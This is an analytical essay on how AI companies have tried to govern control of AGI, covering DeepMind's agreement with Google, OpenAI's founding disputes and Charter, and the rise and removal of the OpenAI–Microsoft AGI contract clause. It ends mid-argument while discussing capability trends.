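Companies now set their own danger levels one model at a time, but years earlier DeepMind's founders negotiated a contract about who would control AGI itself, and OpenAI's founders nearly split over the same question. Both cases look like Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's worries put into practice, but this resemblance is only weak evidence that the theory influenced the founders. People who sell a company usually want to keep some power over it, whatever they think about superintelligence, and people who start a rival to Google have ordinary reasons to distrust Google. The theory is a convincing cause only if the founders knew it before they acted or did things that ordinary motives do not explain.

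### DeepMind's agreement with Google

Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. According to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, which quotes the magazine, the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The magazine's source was a person familiar with the deal, and the agreement is not public.

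Retellings differ on who would have controlled AGI. In 9to5Google's headline it is DeepMind, but in the article it is the board. Futurism reported that Hassabis and his original team controlled the board. In *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a 2021 article from The Verge, the board would own any AGI outright. All three exclude Google, so any version in which Google gains control reverses the terms of the contract. But none of them establishes how independent the board was. DeepMind would not name the board's members, who were rumoured to include all three founders. If the board consisted of the founders, the contract would have moved control of AGI from Google's managers to three of Google's employees, without the check on everyone that a board of outsiders would have provided.

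Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cannot have inspired this contract, because Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and the book came out that summer. The founders could have met the same ideas in Good's essay, Bostrom's earlier papers or the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. DeepMind listed Bostrom as an adviser to an ethics unit it opened in 2017, but by then the contract was more than three years old.

An AGI clause was also easy for a buyer to concede in 2014. If Google thought there was a 1 percent chance that DeepMind would ever build AGI, the clause cost it a hundredth of whatever AGI was worth, compared with half if it thought the chance was 50 percent. Bargaining therefore explains the contract about as well as the theory does, and it predicts that Google would become less willing to honour such a promise as AGI seemed more likely.

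The safety board's first meeting, in August 2015, was a failure, and DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a stronger legal structure. Sebastian Mallaby describes the negotiation in his book *The Infinity Machine*. He talked with Demis Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so the book is a good guide to how Hassabis sees his own motives but a weaker one to how Google saw them.

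DeepMind's talks with Google about autonomy ended in April 2021. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the founders had wanted, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. According to The Verge, Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had invested. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone. Hassabis told his staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research from then on. DeepMind said it still had operational autonomy. The Journal did not report what happened to the earlier ethics board. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that Google combined DeepMind with its other main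 AI research group in April 2023 to speed up its work.

The founders wanted a nonprofit structure for a reason close to the theory's, so the theory may well explain their request. But their bargaining position explains the outcome. It was strongest before they sold the company, and afterwards they depended on Google for several hundred million pounds a year. If fear of a decisive moment had driven both sides, the controls should have become stronger as AI improved.

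Without a contract, Hassabis had to rely on personal influence. In August 2026 he gave up day-to-day control and became DeepMind's chairman, saying he wanted "to focus on the big picture". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that the executive who now runs the unit answers to Google's chief executive. A month before becoming chairman, Hassabis had proposed a different kind of oversight, which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as an industry standards body, with a majority-independent board, that would test leading models for up to 30 days before release. This body would examine one model after another, whereas the board in the 2014 contract had its main power only if AGI appeared.

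### The founding of OpenAI

The evidence on OpenAI is much better, because Elon Musk, who co-founded it, later sued it and made many of its early emails public. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, includes the exchange. Altman sent his email before DeepMind's safety board had met, so the failure of that meeting cannot have prompted the idea for OpenAI, though it may have strengthened the case for it.

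In June, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant in unclear cases: Musk, Bill Gates, two other technology billionaires and Altman. In a November email, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Both plans assume that the critical decisions would be few and recognisable enough for a handful of directors to make.

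It is harder to say how much of this came from Bostrom. A commenter on the LessWrong compilation writes that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015, but gives no source. Emails from January 2016, which appear on Internal Tech Emails, are stronger evidence because they show Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, discussing its policy in the theory's terms within a month of its launch. Hassabis had sent Musk a blog essay called "Should AI Be Open?" and invited him to answer it. Sutskever replied that the essay was concerned with a "hard takeoff", in which publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe AI.

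Sutskever accepted part of the argument. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", according to VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*. Musk answered "Yup" (OpenAI, 2024). Recruitment therefore explains why OpenAI first published its work, and the theory helps explain why it planned to stop. The theory also suited Hassabis, who used it to argue against openness at a competitor that wanted to catch up with him.

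By 2017, Sutskever had a reason to expect a decisive moment that came from extrapolating hardware progress and owed little to Bostrom. In a July email he argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so faster hardware would make more breakthroughs possible. He expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster each year for four or five years, a 10,000-fold gain in four. If researchers had found the right algorithm, an overnight experiment might then use enough computing power to create "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He wanted OpenAI to secure an overwhelming hardware advantage so that it could set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

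Sutskever also thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, which was still far more than donors would give. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sketched a path from a nonprofit in 2017 to a company that also made hardware in 2018, and then to a "government project", whose date he marked with question marks. The company would have to come before any government project, so someone would have to control it.

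### The 2017 dispute over control

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own 50 to 60 percent of the new company. In September 2017 he proposed a board of seven, on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have the other three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, as the board grew to twelve members, or sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of sixteen, his four appointees would have a quarter of the votes. But all but one of the directors had to approve each new member, so any two of Musk's appointees on the first board could have stopped it from growing.

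Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so it would be foolish to build a company in which Musk could. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil over avoiding AI* reported that the two also had doubts about Altman, including whether political goals motivated him. Musk ended the talks within ten minutes of their message.

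This letter is the best evidence that beliefs about AGI changed what OpenAI's founders did. The founders who wrote it admitted that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control. They then pressed it and lost their main funder. They would have had little reason to press it if they had only been bargaining.

But they also had other motives. Brockman wrote in his journal in November 2017 that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public mission, and that they wanted Musk out. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints these passages with the company's commentary, along with notes of a September call. On the call, Sutskever suggested that the mission should be to reduce existential risk "by building friendly AGI", terms that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made familiar. Musk worried about losing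 the "moral high ground" when the nonprofit became something else. OpenAI chose these documents to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so they probably make him look worse than a neutral selection would.

The founders' fear of a dictatorship also did not require a sudden jump in progress. In their letter, Sutskever and Brockman expected Musk to hold on to control as the company made "genuine progress towards AGI", which could take years. They did need to believe that AGI would give its controller enormous power, and OpenAI's founders relied on this claim more than on any other part of the theory.

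Both distrust of Google and the theory contributed to OpenAI's founding, and neither would have been enough alone. In 2016 Musk complained about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, and he has said that he backed OpenAI because Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously. Somebody who distrusts Google with personal data can use another search engine, but founding a laboratory so that Google will not build AGI first also requires believing that being first matters a great deal.

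The theory also contained a warning that the founders ignored. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each extra team tends to make the race more dangerous, and OpenAI was an extra team. Someone who took the whole argument seriously would have tried hard to join DeepMind or reach a binding agreement with it before competing. One commenter on the email compilation guesses that people like Musk would have found some reason to start their own project no matter who was ahead. This seems too dismissive, since the founders expressed the same beliefs in private, but ambition helps explain why they put their fear of a bad winner ahead of their fear of a race.

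### The stop-and-assist clause

Brockman expressed the fear of a race in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018. He wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it OpenAI had to show it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In its Charter, published later that year, OpenAI said it was worried about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

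It is hard to tell whether OpenAI promised to stop competing out of belief or for its reputation. Brockman made the argument privately before OpenAI made it publicly, and added that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", which suggests that he meant it. But he was also writing to a donor he hoped to keep, on behalf of an organisation that was losing recruits over pay and needed to offer them something else. Even if OpenAI had made the promise purely for its image, the theory would still have influenced it through its audience, since a promise to stop competing impresses only people who already fear a race.

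This provision follows the theory more closely than any other in either case. An ordinary company does not promise to help a competitor at the moment when winning would be most valuable. Bostrom's arguments about races give a reason to make that promise, while distrust of Google and the founders' quarrel over control do not.

The promise is very loose because the Charter does not name anyone to judge whether a rival has reached the trigger. In practice OpenAI judges, and small differences of opinion matter. If a project has a steady 30 percent chance of building AGI each year, its chance over two years is $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51 percent, which meets the trigger. At 25 percent a year, the chance is 44 percent, and OpenAI can go on competing. Nobody can forecast AGI precisely enough to tell 25 percent a year from 30. The trigger is also only what a typical agreement "might" contain.

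"Value-aligned" is even more open to interpretation, because the Charter does not explain whose values count or how anyone would check. In early 2018, Musk thought Google was so far ahead that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure", which made DeepMind the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. But a few months earlier, Sutskever and Brockman had written that they feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. They might well have refused to call DeepMind value-aligned, and the clause would then not have applied to the one competitor that seemed likely to trigger it.

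The clause also works properly only if there is a single clear leader. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that somebody will build AGI within two years, and that five projects, including OpenAI, are equally likely to be first. Each has an 18 percent chance, so none triggers the clause, although the late-stage race that OpenAI feared is already under way. Even with two equal projects, the rival's chance is 45 percent, still below the 50 percent threshold. If "success" means building AGI, whether first or not, all five might pass 50 percent together, and OpenAI would have to assist four competitors at once or choose one.

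Stopping would also do less good in a crowded field. In the version of the racing model where abilities are public and teams fear losing the race as much as they fear disaster, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams. If one of them withdraws, the race ends and the other can be fully safe. With five teams the chance is 83 percent, and if one withdraws at random it falls only to 80 percent. OpenAI's help might widen the leader's advantage and reduce the risk further, but three other teams would still be racing.

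Whether any competitor has met the condition depends on what success means. If it means beating OpenAI to AGI, probably none has, because no rival is clearly far enough ahead. If it means building AGI within two years, there is at least a case that Anthropic has met it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Amodei suspects that AI able to do most or all jobs is much less than five years away. Hassabis wrote in August that AGI felt "close at hand". But neither gave odds of AGI within two years, both lead organisations that sell AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such systems to fail at much real work. OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly whether any rival meets the condition.

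### *Our principles* and the Charter

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of its principles that does not repeat the promise. Press reports said the company had deleted the clause, but a copy of its website dated 24 June still showed the Charter with the clause. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles changed, but did not say whether the new document replaced the Charter.

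The closest passage is about cooperation. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have solved serious safety or social problems well enough to continue. This suits a field of many developers better than the Charter does, because it allows for several efforts and recurring problems. It is also vaguer, with no stated trigger for cooperation, and OpenAI could cooperate in this way without giving up its own project.

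Some of the founders' thinking survives. In June 2015, Altman told Musk that the "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. He now warns that a handful of companies could end up controlling superintelligence, and says he would much rather people held that power in a decentralised way. Since 2015, OpenAI has grown from having no staff to being, in his words, "a much larger force in the world", and it is now one of the companies he warns about.

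OpenAI's willingness to lose a race has held up less well. Its Charter promised that, in the right circumstances, OpenAI would give up its competitive position without asking its competitors to do the same. In November 2026, however, Altman and Brockman wanted rivals to accept the same limits as OpenAI.

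## Contracts that depended on AGI being declared

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was a commercial contract, unlike its public promise to help a rival, which nobody could easily enforce. Microsoft could have lost rights worth billions of dollars if AGI was declared, so the two companies had to settle what AGI was, who could declare it and what would happen afterwards. They changed their answers several times between 2019 and 2026, and eventually stopped making payments depend on AGI.

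*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), follows the clause through OpenAI's announcements and press reports. The table combines his history with terms made public elsewhere.

| Version | Definition of AGI | Who decided | What AGI would end | Problem it seems to have addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board, as OpenAI later described it | Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms, as far as they concerned the AGI system | Raising money without giving an investor AGI |
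| 2023 (reported) | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board, by its public account | The same | OpenAI could have declared AGI before its investors had earned their return |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI declared, an expert panel verified | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and access to research methods | OpenAI was judging its own case |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | New investors had raised doubts about Microsoft's position |
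| April 2026 | None needed | Nobody | No payment or product licence | Open-ended payments, and limits on selling through other clouds |

### The 2019 contract

In July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It took $1 billion from Microsoft and planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" for Microsoft to sell, while keeping AGI itself. Fortune (2024) quoted OpenAI's later description of the arrangement, in which "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and such a system falls outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. On this wording, Microsoft would have kept its rights to the older models after the board decided that OpenAI had attained AGI.

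Microsoft probably saw the clause as a minor concession, as Google may have seen DeepMind's. GeekWire reports that during an internal debate around January 2018, Harry Shum, the head of Microsoft's AI research, recalled visiting OpenAI a year earlier and seeing no "immediate breakthrough in AGI".

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's Charter. But when OpenAI announced the deal in 2019, it described AGI as a system that could master a field at the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A system might meet that description by mastering mathematics, law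 and medicine, and still be unable to do most paid work.

The contract's definition is also hard to apply. Suppose an AI outperforms people in six out of ten occupations, but those six account for only 40 percent of all wages. The AI meets the definition if "most" refers to the number of occupations, but not if it refers to their value. Falling prices could also make an AI stop meeting the definition even though it is as capable as before. If the work at which it outperforms people is worth $60 of every $100 in the economy, and automation cuts the price of that work by 90 percent, its share falls to $6 out of $46, or 13 percent.

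### Capped profits and the $100 billion test

The $100 billion figure came from the way OpenAI paid its investors. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped returns for the first investors at 100 times what they put in and expected lower multiples for later ones. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. If investor $i$ puts in $K_i$ and has a cap of $m_i$ times that amount, the most that all of them together can receive is

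$$T = \sum_i m_i K_i$$

The founders wanted outside capital, but they also thought AGI might produce more wealth than any investor should own. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a 2018 term sheet that advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play in a post-AGI world. Altman later told Musk that he had seen no other way to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". In 2023, the columnist Matt Levine imagined how this would end, with the nonprofit board paying the investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to running AI for everyone's benefit.

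In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had tied AGI to the caps on investors' profits. Under this financial definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Documents that OpenAI had given investors put that total at about $100 billion. A cap of 100 times an investment of $1 billion would produce this figure, as would an average cap of just under eight times the roughly $13 billion that Microsoft had invested by 2023.

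The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the profit test as an addition to the older standard, although critics joked that AGI now meant $100 billion in profit. A system had to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to make that much profit. The test therefore did little to clarify the older standard. It protected investors by preventing OpenAI from withdrawing its best technology until that technology could earn enough to pay them in full.

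Judging a system's "ability to generate" profit also requires a forecast, which depends on the competition. If five developers build equally capable systems and undercut one another's prices, the systems might do most of the world's work without earning any developer $100 billion. A company with a monopoly could meet the condition with a much weaker system. The condition works best if a single project reaches AGI far ahead of everyone else, and it becomes less reliable as more developers catch up.

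The clause was unlikely to take effect for years. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, and a source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030.

### The expert panel

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract that still depended on reaching AGI, although both companies' chief executives had said earlier that year that AGI was a poor milestone. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in February that claiming to have reached AGI would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August.

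They signed it as part of a reorganisation in which OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which ended the caps on returns. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent at about $135 billion. This was around ten times what Microsoft had invested, and more than the $100 billion that the earliest investors could supposedly have received under the caps.

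Under the new terms, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Less now depended on the result, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if they were AGI, subject to unspecified safety guardrails. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, the sharing of revenue, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The research access would last only through 2030 in any case, but it covered models that OpenAI used only internally, so a verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most advanced unreleased work.

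The panel dealt with an obvious conflict of interest. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the later amendment, puts the share of revenue that OpenAI paid at 20 percent. On annual revenue of $20 billion, that comes to

$$0.20 \times \$20\text{ billion} = \$4\text{ billion a year}$$

or about $11 million a day. OpenAI knew more than anyone else about what its unreleased systems could do, and it stood to save $4 billion for each year by which it brought the declaration forward. Microsoft had the opposite incentive. If it could delay verification for six months by disputing the evidence, it would collect another $2 billion.

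The stakes were probably somewhat lower, because Microsoft also paid OpenAI 20 percent of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. If verification ended payments in both directions, and those sales were $5 billion a year, OpenAI would save $4 billion and lose $1 billion. Microsoft also owned 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would recover part of its loss through the value of its shares. But OpenAI would still gain $3 billion a year by deciding that a vague definition had been met, so it needed a check on its judgement.

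The panel was only a partial check. It could reject a declaration, but under the published terms OpenAI had to make one first, so outsiders could not use the panel if OpenAI kept quiet. OpenAI might have done so if it feared new regulation or public alarm more than it wanted the money. The companies also did not publish the definition that the panel would use. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a commentary on the deal, asked who would choose the experts. If each company picked people who shared its view of AGI, the panel would repeat the dispute it was supposed to settle.

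The October contract also contained a more practical trigger. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Engineers can measure the computing power a training run uses, and can often calculate it in advance. Computing power is a crude guide to ability, but two companies that disagree about what AGI means can still agree on whether a run exceeded the limit.

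On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement the same day, saying that the announcement did not change the October terms. Willison quotes a line from it saying that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were "unchanged". This version of the clause lasted another two months.

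### The April 2026 amendment

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same description of a new agreement. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would continue through 2032 but become non-exclusive, and OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider.

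The companies did not mention AGI in the announcement. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a Brazilian news report, adds that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. The announcement leaves open what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods, which under the October terms would have lapsed once AGI was verified. Those rights may still depend on AGI under the unpublished text, but the main payments and the product licence no longer do.

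The immediate reason for the change was commercial. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that OpenAI wanted to offer its products on Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft thought this might violate their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted at a dispute but did not go to court.

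Removing AGI also made the payments easier to value. Suppose that OpenAI owes Microsoft $4 billion at the end of each of the next five years, unless a panel has verified AGI by then. Without the clause, Microsoft would receive $20 billion. If there is a 5 percent chance of verification each year, it can expect

$$4\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^5) \approx \$17.2\text{ billion}$$

and if the chance is 20 percent, it can expect only about $10.8 billion. An optimist and a sceptic about AI would therefore disagree by more than $6 billion over the value of the same contract, even if both were completely honest. They would also find it hard to explain the contract to new investors, and Exame reports that OpenAI wanted to prepare for a stock market listing.

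A fixed end date and a cap remove this disagreement. The cap is $38 billion, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire relays. At 20 percent of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion. That would happen before the end of 2030 if its revenue averaged more than about $41 billion a year. The companies can still disagree about how fast OpenAI will grow, but an accountant can determine when the payments are complete.

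### Brockman's "AGI era"

Four months after the companies dropped the clause, Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He was introducing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, at a press briefing on 3 September, which he ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model", but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

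Under the October terms, lawyers would have had to ask whether Brockman's remark was a declaration. He was OpenAI's president, but he had given a hedged personal opinion. If OpenAI had followed it with a formal declaration, the panel would have had to decide whether Astra outperformed people at most valuable work, or met whatever other standard the companies had agreed in private, and billions of dollars would have depended on the answer. His remark was marketing, and perhaps a sincere judgement, but because of the April amendment it did not change what either company owed the other, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continued.

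The contract recognised only two states, before AGI and after it, which fitted badly with how OpenAI had come to describe its own progress. Fortune reported in 2024 that the company used a five-level scale and thought it was close to the second level. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might still suddenly announce a "Eureka!" moment, because reaching AGI would change everything in its favour. By the time Brockman made a similar announcement, OpenAI no longer had that commercial reason to do so.

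### Musk's attempt to have a court decide

Elon Musk tried to have a court, rather than OpenAI's board, decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In his *Complaint* (2024), filed in San Francisco on 29 February, he asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He cited GPT-4's high scores on exams, including the US bar exam, and argued that OpenAI's new board was not equipped to decide independently.

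Musk feared that a board too friendly to Microsoft would declare AGI too late, while the revenue share gave OpenAI a reason to declare it too early. A clause that leaves the decision to one interested party invites both suspicions. If the board declares nothing, outsiders can't tell whether AGI has not arrived or the board is unwilling to admit that it has.

GPT-4 was a weak candidate for AGI under the contract's definition. It could answer exam questions better than most law graduates, but it could not take over a lawyer's caseload, let alone do most other paid work. If the court had ruled for Musk, Microsoft could have lost its right to a model it was already selling. The judge would have had to base that ruling on a phrase the companies had never made precise.

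No court ruled on whether GPT-4 or any other model was AGI. When Musk's later federal case reached trial in 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, and The Information quotes her saying that the question was "whether there was a breach of charitable trust". Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI had breached a trust created by $38 million of early donations when it turned to profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. In May, jurors found that Musk had waited too long to bring his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reports.

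OpenAI became commercial in stages, which probably made the timing of Musk's lawsuit harder to argue, because legal time limits run from a particular event. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model in 2020, when Musk publicly complained that Microsoft had "essentially captured" it. In 2022 he called OpenAI's $20 billion valuation a "bait and switch". Quartz (2026) reports his testimony that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 finally convinced him about OpenAI's direction. Each stage gave Musk a possible reason to sue and OpenAI an argument that he should have sued earlier.

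### A trigger that scales

AGI may still matter in other contracts. In February 2026, The Information reported that $35 billion of Amazon's investment in OpenAI might depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. If so, nobody may ever have to decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI, because a stock market listing would also release the money, and anyone can check the date of a listing. An alternative condition like this makes a vague trigger much less dangerous, although the two companies could still argue about AGI if the listing were delayed.

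Researchers had already designed a way to share AI's gains that didn't require anyone to declare AGI. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, including Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, turned Bostrom's idea of a pledge to share very high profits into a schedule of payments. A company's payments would depend on its annual profits as a share of world output, and the rate would rise in brackets, like an income tax.

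Suppose, along the lines of their illustration, that a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of profits above that. If world output were $100 trillion, the company would owe the following.

| Annual profit | Amount owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
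| $100 billion | nothing | 0% |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.9% |
| $5 trillion | $809 billion | 16% |
| $20 trillion | $6.8 trillion | 34% |

Accountants could still disagree about profit, but less money would depend on each disagreement. If their profit figures for a company earning $500 billion differed by $10 billion, the amount owed would change by $100 million. Under the Microsoft clause, a disagreement over the meaning of "most" could have decided whether OpenAI owed $4 billion a year or nothing.

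OpenAI's capped returns were a cruder version of this idea. Investors kept their returns up to the cap, and the nonprofit received everything above it. The caps also did not require anyone to recognise AGI. But as investors approached the cap, they would have little more to gain from the company's growth, so they would have a strong reason to press for the cap's removal. Investors have less reason to fight a bracket that takes half of the highest profits, because they keep the other half.

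A company can keep its profits below the Windfall Clause's threshold by reinvesting its income or moving profits to another firm. In its 2018 term sheet, OpenAI reserved the right to reinvest all its cash and never make a profit. A developer could therefore transform much of the economy and owe nothing for years. The Windfall Clause also covers only money, whereas the Microsoft clause was meant to determine who controlled AGI as well. A system might be dangerous long before it was profitable, and a commercial partner could have been using it for years by the time a profit threshold took effect.

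### Why the clause did not last

A contract trigger can work even when progress is gradual. Contracts often turn gradual change into a definite event by choosing a number and someone to measure it. For example, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft add up gradually, and the companies readily agreed to stop them at a fixed total. But they had trouble finding a number for AGI that measured what they cared about.

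Their attempts to do so show that the vagueness was more than careless drafting. Profit is fairly easy to measure, but it depends on competition as much as on ability. Computing power is even easier to measure, but better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of it can do. The original definition was closer to what OpenAI wanted to keep out of Microsoft's hands, but nobody could apply it reliably. This would have mattered much less if AGI had arrived unmistakably, as early writers expected, because the parties could have agreed that it had arrived without agreeing on a definition. Because progress was gradual, they had to rely on the contract's wording.

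Even so, the companies kept the vague clause for almost seven years. By 2026, OpenAI needed more computing power and more customers than one partner could provide, and the payments had grown large enough that Microsoft wanted them guaranteed. Commercial needs therefore seem to be the main reason the clause ended when it did. The companies replaced it in stages, setting a fixed end date for Microsoft's product rights in October 2025 and for the payments in April 2026.

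It is harder to explain why OpenAI gave up its right to stop paying Microsoft once AGI arrived. OpenAI's president would soon say that he thought it had arrived, and if so, the right was about to become very valuable. But to use it, OpenAI would have had to persuade a panel and perhaps then a court, with Microsoft contesting every step. The vague definition of AGI made the right worth less and so easier to trade away, while permission to sell through Amazon was worth something immediately.

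Microsoft also gave up its exclusive licence and accepted a cap on OpenAI's payments. But OpenAI had promised in 2019 that its board could keep AGI out of commercial hands, and the published terms let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however capable they become.

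## Whether progress and release are still gradual

OpenAI and Microsoft struggled to use AGI as a trigger partly because no model improved on the last by enough for everyone to agree that AGI had arrived. On broad measures of ability, this was still true of public models in December 2026. But scores on some individual tests had risen sharply within months, and developers had stronger models than the public did. An outside study also found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

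### A steady index and a leaping test score

The research group Epoch AI combines at least four test results for each model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary because Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. According to Globaia, old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

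Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated a steady pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. If that pace had continued from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the leading model would have scored about 165 when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* gives Astra's score as 169, and Epoch's own page on the model gives 167. Astra was two to four points above the trend, or about two to three months ahead of it.

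Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, rose much more abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 percent when it came out in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7 percent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

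A leap like this can come from steady improvement. Suppose that a model's chance of success, $p$, depends on how far its capability $C$ exceeds the test's difficulty $D$:

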